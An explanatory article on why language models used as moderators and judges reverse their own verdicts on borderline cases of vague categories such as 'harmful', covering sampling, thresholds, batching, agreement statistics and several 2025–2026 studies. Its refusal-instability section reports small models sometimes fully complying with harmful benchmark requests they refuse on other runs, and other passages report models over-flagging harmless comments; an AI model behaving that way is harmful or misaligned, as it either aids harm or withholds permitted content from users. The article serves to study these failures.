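# When AI models contradict themselves on borderline cases of vague categories such as "harmful" and "explicit"

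## What does it mean for a model to disagree with itself about a borderline case?

Websites now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide which posts to hide, and researchers use them to label millions of comments. Many of the categories these models apply are vague predicates, words such as "tall", "harmful" or "explicit" that clearly apply to some cases and clearly don't apply to others, but also have borderline cases, where neither is clear. When a model is given the same borderline case twice, it sometimes answers yes once and no once.

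Someone commented on a news site, "Dude, are you stalking him? Kinda creepy." None of the people who rated the comment called it toxic, but Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, did, according to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), a study of how language models label news comments. Suppose a site asks a model whether this comment is harmful and the model answers yes, then answers no when the site sends exactly the same request again. This reversal is hypothetical, because Yue does not report repeated answers for single comments. But when Yue had Haiku label about 60,000 comments a second time, its verdict changed on 2.4% of them.

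### Several meanings, and no clear edge to any of them

"Harmful" is both ambiguous, because it has more than one meaning, and vague, because its meanings have no sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates the difference with the word "child", which can mean anybody's offspring, of any age, or a young person. A speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but they can't resolve the vagueness of the second meaning that way. Declaring that "child" means anyone under eighteen gives the word a new, stipulated sense and leaves the ordinary sense as vague as before.

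Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, distinguish three meanings of "harmful" that moderation labels often mix. A text can be harmful because severe or repeated offensive language dominates it, because its author intends harm (which excludes quoting or criticising offensive material), or because it gives usable guidance for hurting someone. The stalking comment offers no guidance, so it is clearly harmless in the third sense, and its wording is fairly mild. It is unclear whether its author was taking a jab at a stranger, joking with a friend, or really worried about the man in question. Two moderators who disagree about the comment may simply have different senses in mind, in which case specifying the sense would resolve their disagreement.

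Even if the site settled on intention, people could still disagree about how hostile the author has to be. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they turned their criteria into labels. They had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, then chose cut-offs. Under the intention criterion, a text counted as unsafe if its harm-related theme and its approving or directive stance both scored above 3, and the stance score exceeded the author's neutrality score by more than 2. Each of these numbers is a threshold, the point on a graded scale where the verdict changes from no to yes. The researchers present them as moderate settings, not as the one correct level of strictness. That seems right, since nothing in the meaning of "harmful" favours 3 over 4.

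The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes relative borderline cases, which further inquiry could settle, from absolute ones, which no inquiry could. The stalking comment might be only a relative case, since the rest of the thread could show two friends teasing each other. The annotators for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) had a similar problem with sentences telling someone to go back to a named region, where the harm depends on the context. They discussed these cases and agreed to label them non-harmful, which gives a usable rule but doesn't show that the meaning of "harmful" requires that label. A case that stays open even with the full context is an absolute borderline case, and philosophers disagree about whether any verdict on it is correct.

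### How a model arrives at a yes or a no

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has to answer with a single word, the verdict comes down to two scores, *a* for "yes" and *b* for "no". Leaving all other tokens aside, the probability of a yes is

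P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can often choose. The software then samples: it draws one of the two words at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose the stalking comment gets a 0.55 probability of "yes" at temperature 1. Over many runs, the yes-share, the fraction of runs that answer yes, will settle near 55%. Two runs will disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). For an explicit death threat with a 0.99 probability of "yes", two runs will disagree only 2% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the more likely answer even more likely. At T = 0.2, the comment's probability of "yes" rises from 0.55 to 0.73. As T approaches zero, the software picks the higher-scoring word every time, so the answers become consistent even though the two scores are as close as before.

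Setting the temperature to zero reduces reversals but doesn't eliminate them. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether fairly small models refuse the same request each time, and found an average flip rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four commercial models ten times each at temperature zero, mostly asking which of two chatbot answers was better, and all four changed some verdicts. Ayyagari suspects that features of the computing service are responsible, but did not test this. For instance, computers round when they add long lists of numbers, so the total can change with the order of addition, which can depend on which other customers' requests arrive at the same moment. This would fit the finding that reversals were concentrated on close calls, since a rounding error can change a one-word answer only when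 the model's scores for the two options are nearly tied.

Outsiders can sometimes read the lean directly. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of AI moderators, gave models two options, (A) to flag a text and (B) to leave it, and took the probabilities of the two option tokens, rescaled to add up to one. Some providers hide these probabilities, as OpenAI's interface does for gpt-5.4-mini, and the nearest substitute is then the share of "yes" answers over repeated runs. The lean is harder to measure in models that reason in writing before they answer, because each run can sample a different line of reasoning, and the probability of "yes" at the end depends on that reasoning.

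The answer format matters too, because a bare yes or no hides the difference between 0.55 and 0.99. Yue's main question did include a "hard to say" option, but the analysis counted that answer as not flagging the comment. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) illustrates how much requiring a winner can overstate the difference between two answers. Two OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair, and also scored each answer separately out of 10. The average gap between paired scores was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models still named winners, and on average 13.6% of the runs on a pair went against the majority verdict.

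### Four things people call inconsistency

In the imagined example of the stalking comment, the same model reverses its answer when it is run again on the same request. People also call three other things "inconsistent", and these have different causes.

One kind of self-disagreement is a change in the model's decision when its instructions are reworded. The site might rephrase its policy without meaning to change it, and *Case as Judge* (2026), a proposal for a different kind of moderation system, warns that even minor changes of policy wording can alter decisions on the same content. Hu tested whether models kept their overall tendency to flag too much or too little, across twelve pairings of a model with a test set. Paraphrasing the instructions preserved the tendency in eleven pairings, but swapping which letter stood for "flag" reversed it in four. Adding detail to a policy changes the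 specification, the written rule that the judge has to apply. Even so, in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), decisions to flag stayed largely stable as the instructions grew more detailed.

The wording of the post can also vary. Yue replaced "you" with "they" in thousands of comments. "Dude, are you stalking him? Kinda creepy." was classified as toxic, but the version with "they" was not. Among clearly non-toxic comments at least two replies deep in a thread, the swap cut the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. It's debatable whether the two versions are the same case, since an accusation aimed at the person you're talking to is arguably ruder than gossip about someone else. But a drop that large on comments the raters found harmless looks more like oversensitivity to the pronoun.

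A model's verdict can also change with the surrounding context. When Yue showed Haiku the comment each reply was answering, it flagged 73% of toxic replies to civil comments, up from 65%. Such a change may not be a fault, because the model has new evidence. People's verdicts vary with context too. Raters who saw the earlier comment called 1.2% of one set of replies toxic, while other raters who saw the same replies alone called 7.2% toxic.

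Finally, different models can disagree with each other, which is between-judge disagreement. Of Yue's news comments, Haiku flagged 22%, Sonnet, a larger model from the same family, flagged 27%, and Qwen, a small open model, flagged 57%. These gaps would remain even if each model gave the same verdicts on every run. Self-disagreement means that one judge gives different verdicts on the same case, whether across identical runs, rewordings that keep the meaning, or different occasions.

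### Why 90% agreement can be poor

The obvious way to measure self-disagreement is to run the model twice over a set of posts and count how often the verdicts match. This raw agreement can flatter a judge badly. Here is an invented example with 100 posts:

| | Second run: harmful | Second run: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: harmful | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| First run: not harmful | 5 | 88 | 93 |
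| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The two runs agree on 90 of the 100 posts, but 88 of those are posts that neither run flagged. Of the 12 posts flagged by at least one run, only 2 were flagged by both.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement chance alone would produce. If each run had flagged 7 posts at random, the two would still have agreed on about 87% of posts (0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87). Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the judge actually fills:

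kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the posts had been harmful, with 45 yes–yes pairs, 45 no–no pairs and the same ten mismatches, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. So kappa depends on the mix of cases, and comparing kappas from very different collections of posts is risky. Haiku changed 2.4% of its verdicts, which gives a kappa of 0.93, so its agreement is high even after correcting for chance.

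Correcting for chance also lowers measured agreement between models and people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges of chatbot answers. On one widely used benchmark, the models' raw agreement with human experts ranged from 79% to 85%, and their kappas from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the raw figures leave out the cases that humans called a tie.

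### The same answer again, and the right answer

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer is reliable because it gives the same reading each time, but it isn't accurate. Validity is the broader term for measuring what one set out to measure.

Haiku is a bit like that thermometer. Its kappa with itself was 0.93, but its kappa with the majority of human raters on the same sample of comments was 0.24. Much of the gap is systematic. In the full set of comments that the raters called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12.1% of those with no form of "you" and 50.9% of those with four or more. Taking a vote over ten runs would not help, because every run would have the same bias. Norman and colleagues found something similar in two of their judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which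 repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but favoured answers based on their position.

A model that answers yes to the stalking comment every time is therefore reliable on that comment, but whether its answer is valid depends on the standard used to judge it. Most of the raters considered the comment fine, but a site with a strict written policy against personal remarks could reasonably disagree.

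### Two readings of the reversal

There are two ways to understand a model that says yes to the stalking comment and then no.

On the missing-values reading, the model has no settled priority or standard for classifying the comment, so accidents of sampling or wording determine whether it answers yes or no.

On the miscalibration reading, the model has a standard that settles how to classify the comment, but it applies that standard inconsistently or reports the result inaccurately. Its stated confidence then doesn't match how often its verdicts are correct by that standard.

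## Why do verdicts flip near a threshold?

Verdicts flip most often on close calls, and a simple model of judgment explains why. Suppose a post's hostility has a degree *x* on a scale from 0 to 10, and a judge calls the post harmful if *x* exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were always 6, the judge would never contradict itself. Suppose instead that the judge draws a new threshold on each run from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of the thresholds then fall between 5.5 and 6.5, and about 95% between 5 and 7. In 1907, the mathematician Émile Borel proposed a bell-curve treatment of vague words, though he had variation between speakers in mind.

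The judge says yes whenever the threshold it has drawn lies below *x*, so

P(yes) = P(threshold < x) = Φ((x − 6) / 0.5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Plotted against *x*, this probability traces an S. It stays near 0 for mild posts, climbs steeply around 6 and levels off near 1 for severe ones.

If the probability of a yes is *p*, two independent runs give a yes then a no with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and a no then a yes with the same probability. The chance that they disagree is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 50% when *p* is one half.

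| Degree of the post | Chance of a yes | Two runs disagree | Ten runs include both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 6.25 | 69% | 43% | 97.5% |
| 6.5 | 84% | 27% | 82% |
| 7 | 98% | 4% | 21% |
| 8 | 99.997% | 0.006% | 0.03% |

The figures are symmetric around 6, so two runs on a post at 5 also disagree about 4% of the time. The last column matters when comparing studies because flip rates rise with the number of runs, even if the judge stays the same. A flip rate is the share of cases that receive at least two different verdicts, and each extra run is another chance for a different verdict. A post at 7 has a 4% chance of counting as a flip in a study with two runs and a 21% chance in a study with ten.

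### A fixed threshold and a noisy reading

The same curve results if the threshold stays at 6 and the judge's estimate of the post varies instead. Suppose the estimate on each run is *x* plus an error from a bell curve with a spread of 0.5. The verdict is yes if the error exceeds 6 − *x*. Because the bell curve is symmetric, this probability is again Φ((*x* − 6) / 0.5), so every number in the table stays the same.

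Psychologists call this second version signal detection theory. In the standard account, which *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* sets out, repeated showings of one image produce varying internal values, and the observer reports seeing something when the value exceeds a fixed criterion. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* shows how the usual analysis goes wrong if the criterion actually moves. When an observer's true sensitivity stays constant, more fluctuation in the criterion flattens the response curve, so a researcher who assumes a fixed criterion will underestimate that sensitivity.

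The threshold and the reading can also vary at once. If the threshold has a spread of 0.3 and the reading has a spread of 0.4, the total spread is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Yes-or-no answers show only this total, and even the total depends on the units of the scale. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* points out that researchers usually set the spread of the noise to 1, which is an arbitrary choice.

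If the model has no settled threshold, accidental factors give it a different one on each run. If it has a settled threshold but misjudges how hostile the post is, its answers follow the same S-shaped curve, so the clustering of flips near the threshold doesn't favour missing values over miscalibration. A moving threshold doesn't always mean a missing value either, since an examiner with firm standards can still mark more harshly when tired.

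Random choice between two fixed thresholds would produce a different pattern. Suppose the threshold is 5 under one sense of "harmful" and 7 under another, and the model picks a sense at random on each run. It will answer no to everything below 5, yes to everything above 7, and yes half the time to everything in between. The curve then has a plateau, and a post at 5.1 flips as often as a post at 6. If the model picks the sense with the lower threshold 80% of the time, the plateau sits at 80% and two runs disagree on 32% of those posts. A plateau would therefore be a sign of ambiguity, but ambiguity could also exist without one, because the plateau would disappear into a single slope if each threshold also had a spread of one point or more.

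### A grader with its cut-off in the software

Jev, a commercial grader from TypeSafe, comes close to the version with a fixed threshold. It writes no text. Given a document and a question, it can return the probability that the answer is yes, and the user's software counts 0.5 or more as a yes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran Jev five times on 819 pairs, each made up of a student's chemistry answer and one requirement from the marking scheme. Most of the probabilities changed a little between runs, and only 4% to 36% of pairs, depending on the question format, received the same probability all five times. But only about 3% of pairs changed verdict, and all of these had an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold.

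That is partly arithmetic, because a probability that crosses 0.5 will average close to 0.5 unless it moves a long way. The small size of the movements is more informative. The cut-off can't have moved, so a noisy reading was enough to produce the whole pattern. Jev may still lack a settled standard for chemistry answers, since a shift in some internal standard between runs would also move the probability.

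The verdicts near the cut-off were also barely better than guesses. On a larger set of 8,392 pairs, Jev disagreed with the human label 46% of the time when its probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, and less than 10% of the time when its probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

Perplexity's Decider, a grader of the same type, gave identical verdicts and probabilities on every repeated pair in two runs minutes apart. This consistency reflects its computing set-up more than its standards, because a judge will repeat its verdicts if nothing changes between runs, however many cases fall near its threshold.

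### What changes between runs

Sampling is one source of reversals, and it can produce them even if the model's scores for "yes" and "no" never change. Under the formula for one-word answers, the probability of a yes depends on the gap between the two scores, divided by the temperature. Drawing a word with that probability is equivalent to comparing the gap with a random threshold centred on zero, with a spread of about 1.8 times the temperature. (The threshold follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve.) It is also equivalent to adding noise to the gap and keeping the threshold at zero. In a small check by Rao and Callison-Burch, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 pairs at temperature 1, the only setting it allows.

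Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling, but rounding differences can still tip a near-tie, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. Rounding alone doesn't cause variation, because the same additions in the same order give the same total every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the number of requests a server processes together can change how the software divides up the additions. A request may be processed with two others on one run and with thirty on the next. Fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable but doesn't prevent this variation.

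*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the rounding differences directly. The researchers gave four open models exam questions alongside 1 to 15 other questions, and recorded how much each token's probability changed when the other questions did. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 moved much less. The formula for one-word answers implies a similar pattern, because a small change *d* in the score gap moves a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, which is 0.25*d* at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01*d* at 0.99.

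The size of the movements was similar in all four models. If that holds more widely, models differ in stability mainly because some have more close calls than others. Ayyagari's results at temperature zero point the same way. On the same computing service, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5–10%. But across the judges, among the cases that wavered at all over ten runs, two runs disagreed at similar rates, between 34% and 40%. Sonnet simply had many more wavering cases. (Haiku had only about 19 on one of the tests, so its rate is rough.)

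Those rates are close to what we would expect if the doubtful cases had probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs would then disagree on an average of 1/3 of those cases, the mean of 2p(1 − p), and 9/11 of the cases would waver at least once in ten runs. Two runs would therefore disagree on about 41% of the cases that wavered. This suggests that many of the wavering cases leaned clearly one way.

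Wording works differently, because a given wording pushes verdicts in the same direction on every run. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev with only the marking requirement, then added an instruction defining what it means to meet a requirement. The share of yes verdicts fell from 78.4% to 67.9%, closer to the 59.5% that human markers gave. The instruction seems to have improved Jev's reading of the answers as well as raising its threshold. A higher threshold alone would also have made Jev reject more of the answers that the markers accepted, but its rejection rate for those answers stayed near 10%. An operator who rewrites a prompt can therefore reverse verdicts by moving the threshold, changing the reading, or both, even on a perfectly repeatable system.

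### The other posts in the prompt

To save money, operators often put many posts into one prompt and ask for a list of verdicts. Unlike the grouping that servers do, this puts the other posts in the model's input. When the model writes its twelfth verdict, it has already processed every post in the prompt and its own first eleven verdicts.

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 social-media comments, 2,000 short answers by students and 2,000 Yelp reviews. Each model judged every item alone, and then in three random arrangements with 25 items per prompt. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling could not change the verdicts. For the comments, the models picked one of five levels of harm, and a comment counted as harmful if it reached the level for insults or harassment aimed at a person.

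Randomly rearranging the items changed 11–22% of the decisions on comments and student answers. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed fewer: the larger of the two effects was 4.2–8.4%, depending on the model and task. Numerical noise changed only 0.5–2.1%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were steadier, but rearranging the items still changed 6–15% of their decisions. On the Yelp reviews, the models gave one to five stars, and four or more counted as a yes. Rearranging the reviews changed the star rating of 16–21% of them but only 2.9–3.9% of the yes-or-no decisions. The models were also much more accurate on that task, which fits the idea that the surrounding items matter most when many cases are borderline.

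The formula 2p(1 − p) also applies here if *p* is the probability of a yes across random arrangements. Xie and Alanwar combined it with a bell-curve model of scores to show why a weak influence can reverse so many decisions. If the threshold is the median score, a new arrangement flips 4.5% of decisions when the arrangement accounts for 1% of the variance in scores, and 14.4% when it accounts for 10%. The number of cases close enough to the threshold to flip grows with the spread of the arrangement's effect, which is the square root of its variance.

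An ordinary accuracy check can easily miss verdicts that flip when posts are judged in batches. Xie and Alanwar measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010, because some verdicts improved while others got worse. A site that tested its moderation system only against labelled examples might approve batching without noticing that the verdicts on many posts depend on the other posts in the batch.

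Verdicts also flip on items that a model was sure about when judging them alone, which suggests that flips aren't confined to items near the line. One model graded a student's answer correct with a probability of 0.97 when it saw the answer alone. In one batch it graded the same answer only partly correct, with a probability that rounds to 1.00, and in another batch it went back to correct with equal confidence. Among comments and student answers, new arrangements flipped 6–21% of the items on which a model had been sure when judging them alone, compared with 14–38% of the items on which it had been unsure.

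The bell-curve model can explain confident verdicts that flip, if "near" is defined carefully. The probability a model gives for a verdict reflects how close the competing scores are in that prompt, but not how far they would move in a different prompt. An item can therefore score far from the threshold on every run and still fall on different sides of it. An operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would miss many of these items.

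Xie and Alanwar edited the models' unfinished answers to help separate the influence of earlier verdicts from that of the neighbouring posts. Replacing a model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping the posts, changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the posts while keeping the verdicts changed 9–26%. So a model's own previous answers affect its next one, apart from anything the neighbouring posts contain.

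After a majority vote over nine different orders of each batch, 52–60% of the flips between batches remained. Voting should have removed most of them if they were only noise around the verdict a model gives to an item alone. Even a majority vote over fifteen random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases. Part of this difference is a general change in strictness. Google's Gemma 4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them alone and 31% when it judged them in batches. Most of the remaining disagreement was specific to particular items. The verdict on an item alone isn't automatically better. Where the two verdicts differed, the batch majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

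### Tracing the curve with numbers

It is nearly circular to sort posts by how often a model says yes and then find that those near 50% flip most. Plotting the S-shaped curve properly requires a measure of degree that doesn't come from the model's answers. There is no agreed scale of hostility, but some vague words depend on a quantity that can be counted, such as the number of grains in a heap or the share of balls that are yellow.

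In *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 15 language models and several hundred people about proportions, with questions such as whether "many" balls are yellow if 234 out of 500 are. The total ranged from 10 to 1,000, and the models saw each question in five phrasings. The researchers took people's threshold for "many" to be the lowest proportion at which a majority said yes, and used a matching procedure to find the models' thresholds. They did the same for "few", and for "more than half" and "less than half", whose meanings fix the threshold at 50%.

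Most of the models matched human thresholds more closely for the exact phrases than for the vague words. Their thresholds for the vague words also tended to fall as the total number of balls rose, while people's showed no significant trend. One explanation Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider is that the models partly responded to the raw number, so that 300 yellow balls counted as "many" almost regardless of the total. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

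The result is still a useful warning about S-shaped curves. A model might call 40% "many" when the total is 1,000 but require 55% when the total is 50, and never contradict itself on a repeated question. A researcher who pooled the two totals would find that the model answered yes about half the time at 45%, and might conclude that its threshold was unsettled when it actually depended consistently on the total. Many such dependencies probably go unnoticed in moderation data, since posts differ in topic, length and dialect as well as in hostility.

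*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) studied the reverse task, recording the numbers that Claude Haiku chose when instructions contained vague words such as "slightly". Haiku's numbers roughly followed the order of the words but didn't distinguish between words of similar strength. When the prompt included the system's current settings, these influenced the number more than the word did. Raising the temperature spread the numbers out without restoring the finer distinctions. Near the limits of what the system allowed, Haiku switched between acting, hedging and declining to act. This looks more like alternation between separate policies than gradual change, though choosing a number is a different task from deciding whether a word applies.

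## How often do language models reverse their own verdicts?

Published rates range from less than 1% to about half of all cases. Differences between models and tasks account for much of this spread, as do differences in how researchers count reversals. In a pilot test by Ayyagari, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. Its flip rate, the share of pairs on which its verdict changed at least once, was 20%. In the same 500 verdicts, any two runs disagreed on an average of only 6.4% of the pairs.

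### Refusals of the same request

Erik Larsen tested how consistently models refuse harmful requests in *The Instability of Safety* (latest version October 2026). Larsen sent 876 requests from two standard test collections (491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench) to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and five random seeds, the numbers that initialize the random draws. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

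Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's responses that got the most common label:

SSI = max(number of refusals, number of partial answers, number of full answers) / 20

One request for copyrighted content drew 11 partial answers, 7 full ones and 2 refusals, so its index is 11/20 = 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses share a label.

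| Model | Flip rate over all 20 settings | Flip rate over 5 seeds at temperature 0 | Flip rate over 5 seeds at temperature 1 | Requests with an index below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 11.8% |

The rates over all 20 settings count a request as flipped if the model refuses it at temperature 0 and partly helps at temperature 1. An operator who fixes the temperature would see fewer reversals. Many flips are also fairly mild. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests got more than one label, but this falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

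At temperature zero, the seed should make no difference. Llama gave word-for-word the same response under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Larsen suspects that rounding differences in the hardware cause the variation. Qwen's wording varied on about 82% of requests, but its label varied on only 9.2%.

### Were the unstable requests borderline?

Larsen concludes that models are less consistent on borderline requests, and the best evidence is the difference between topics. The average index was 0.568 for the 112 requests about copyright, 89.3% of which were unstable, compared with 0.990 for the 15 requests about self-harm, none of which were unstable. Larsen attributes this difference to safety training, which gives clear guidance on self-harm, whereas it is less clear whether reproducing a copyrighted text counts as harm.

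That is plausible, but nobody rated how clearly harmful each request was. Larsen assigned the topics afterwards by searching for keywords, and 15 requests are too few to say much about self-harm in general. The topic figures are also hard to reconcile with the totals. They imply about 132 unstable requests in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, but the highest total reported for any one model is about 125. Some requests may have matched the keywords for two topics.

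Responses to copyright requests could also vary for a reason unrelated to harm. A small model that has only partly memorised a passage might quote a few lines on one run, summarise it on another and invent a version on a third. The label could then switch between partial and full compliance even if the model treated copyright the same way each time.

Larsen also reports that, within each model, requests with higher compliance rates were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Much of this correlation follows from how the stability index is calculated. Suppose there were only two labels and a model complied with a request in a fraction *c* of its runs. The index would be the larger of *c* and 1 − *c*. For any request the model usually refuses, that is 1 − *c*, so stability falls as compliance rises. The four models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time, so most requests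 are of this kind. The "partial" label weakens the relationship but doesn't remove it. Having people rate how borderline each request is would avoid this problem.

The labelling model also adds noise. The flip rate for the same Llama 3.1 8B responses rose from 27.3% to 32% when Llama 3.1 70B labelled them instead of Haiku. The two judges agreed on 89% of the 35,040 responses that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.62. Counting only the responses on which they agreed cut the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen treats this drop as the most that labelling noise could explain, since some of the discarded responses did differ from the rest. That is roughly right, though the two judges' labels can also shift together on a response that lies between two labels.

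Finally, refusing a request is different from classifying it as harmful. A model could classify a request as harmful on every run and still vary in how much it helps, and it could refuse a harmless request because it can't do the task. Larsen didn't ask the models whether the requests were harmful. The flips therefore show that the models behave inconsistently, but not that they would reverse a verdict of "harmful" on the same request.

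### Legal questions that divided the judges

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) has better evidence that its cases were hard, because it used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on the strongest arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original cases in training. Three models then received each condensed case 20 times at temperature zero, each time reasoning step by step and naming the party that should win.

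Claude 3.5 Sonnet named both parties at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. Over 20 runs, even a model that names one party 95% of the time has a 64% chance of naming both. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of these questions where nearly all the runs agreed. The researchers also ran o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14.

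A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. One question that all three models answered inconsistently was about free speech in commerce, and depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary". The models found that the restriction met this standard on some runs but not on others. This is a real reversal on a vague predicate, much like the imagined one over the stalking comment. It fits the missing-values reading, since nothing seems to have fixed how much weight each argument should get. But a model could also produce the same pair of answers if those weights were fixed and it applied them inconsistently.

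Competent judges disagreed about every case in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's set, as the dissents show, which is evidence that the cases were difficult. But without unanimous decisions for comparison, the study can't show that models reverse themselves more often when judges disagree.

The dissent was also about the original case, which may be less one-sided than the summary. The models agreed with one another on 70–79% of answers but with the court on only 46–54%. One explanation the researchers consider is that the summaries tilted some questions towards one party.

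The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three, compared with about 11.5 if their instability had been unrelated, and the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. We would expect much more overlap if being borderline were a property of the case alone and caused the flips. Each model may instead have its own threshold, with different questions close to it. A flip would then be much stronger evidence that a case is close for that model than that it is close in law.

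### Judges of summaries and chatbot answers

Many repeated-run studies ask models to judge other models' writing, where the vague word is "better", "coherent" or "fluent" instead of "harmful". In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and sampling switched on. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle more than two runs. By convention, an alpha of 0.8 counts as good.

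| Judge | Is the summary consistent with its source? | Which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same answer on all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. The alpha between different human raters of those conversations was 0.48, so people disagreed with each other slightly more than Qwen disagreed with itself. This comparison is a little unfair to the human raters, because they weren't asked to rate the same conversation twice and so their consistency with themselves wasn't measured.

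The obvious remedy is to switch sampling off. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that this made the models judging summaries only slightly less accurate. Qwen's accuracy fell from an average of 79.4% to 79.2%, which is within the normal variation between its runs.

They didn't test whether the unstable items were borderline. They suggest that scoring a summary for coherence may not be a well-defined task, and that the models may be at fault. All three judges had lower alphas on the more subjective task, as we would expect if it had more borderline cases. But that task also let the judges call a tie, so they had three possible answers instead of two, and the texts were quite different.

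Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, looked more closely at where the reversals fall. The study used Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to difficult prompts. There were 253 prompts on coding and 247 on mathematics. Yorke kept the answers of GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini fixed and had GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, judge each pair twice, once in each order, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. The average of the two scores determined a win, a tie or a loss.

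In Yorke's comparison of two models, two runs with the same instructions disagreed on 21.2% of prompts. Most of these prompts changed to or from a tie, and only 2.0% of all prompts switched from one winner to the other. In Ayyagari's full study, two runs differed on at most 9.7% of comparisons. Yorke had deliberately picked models with close overall scores, which produces many near-ties, and each outcome depended on two calls to the judge.

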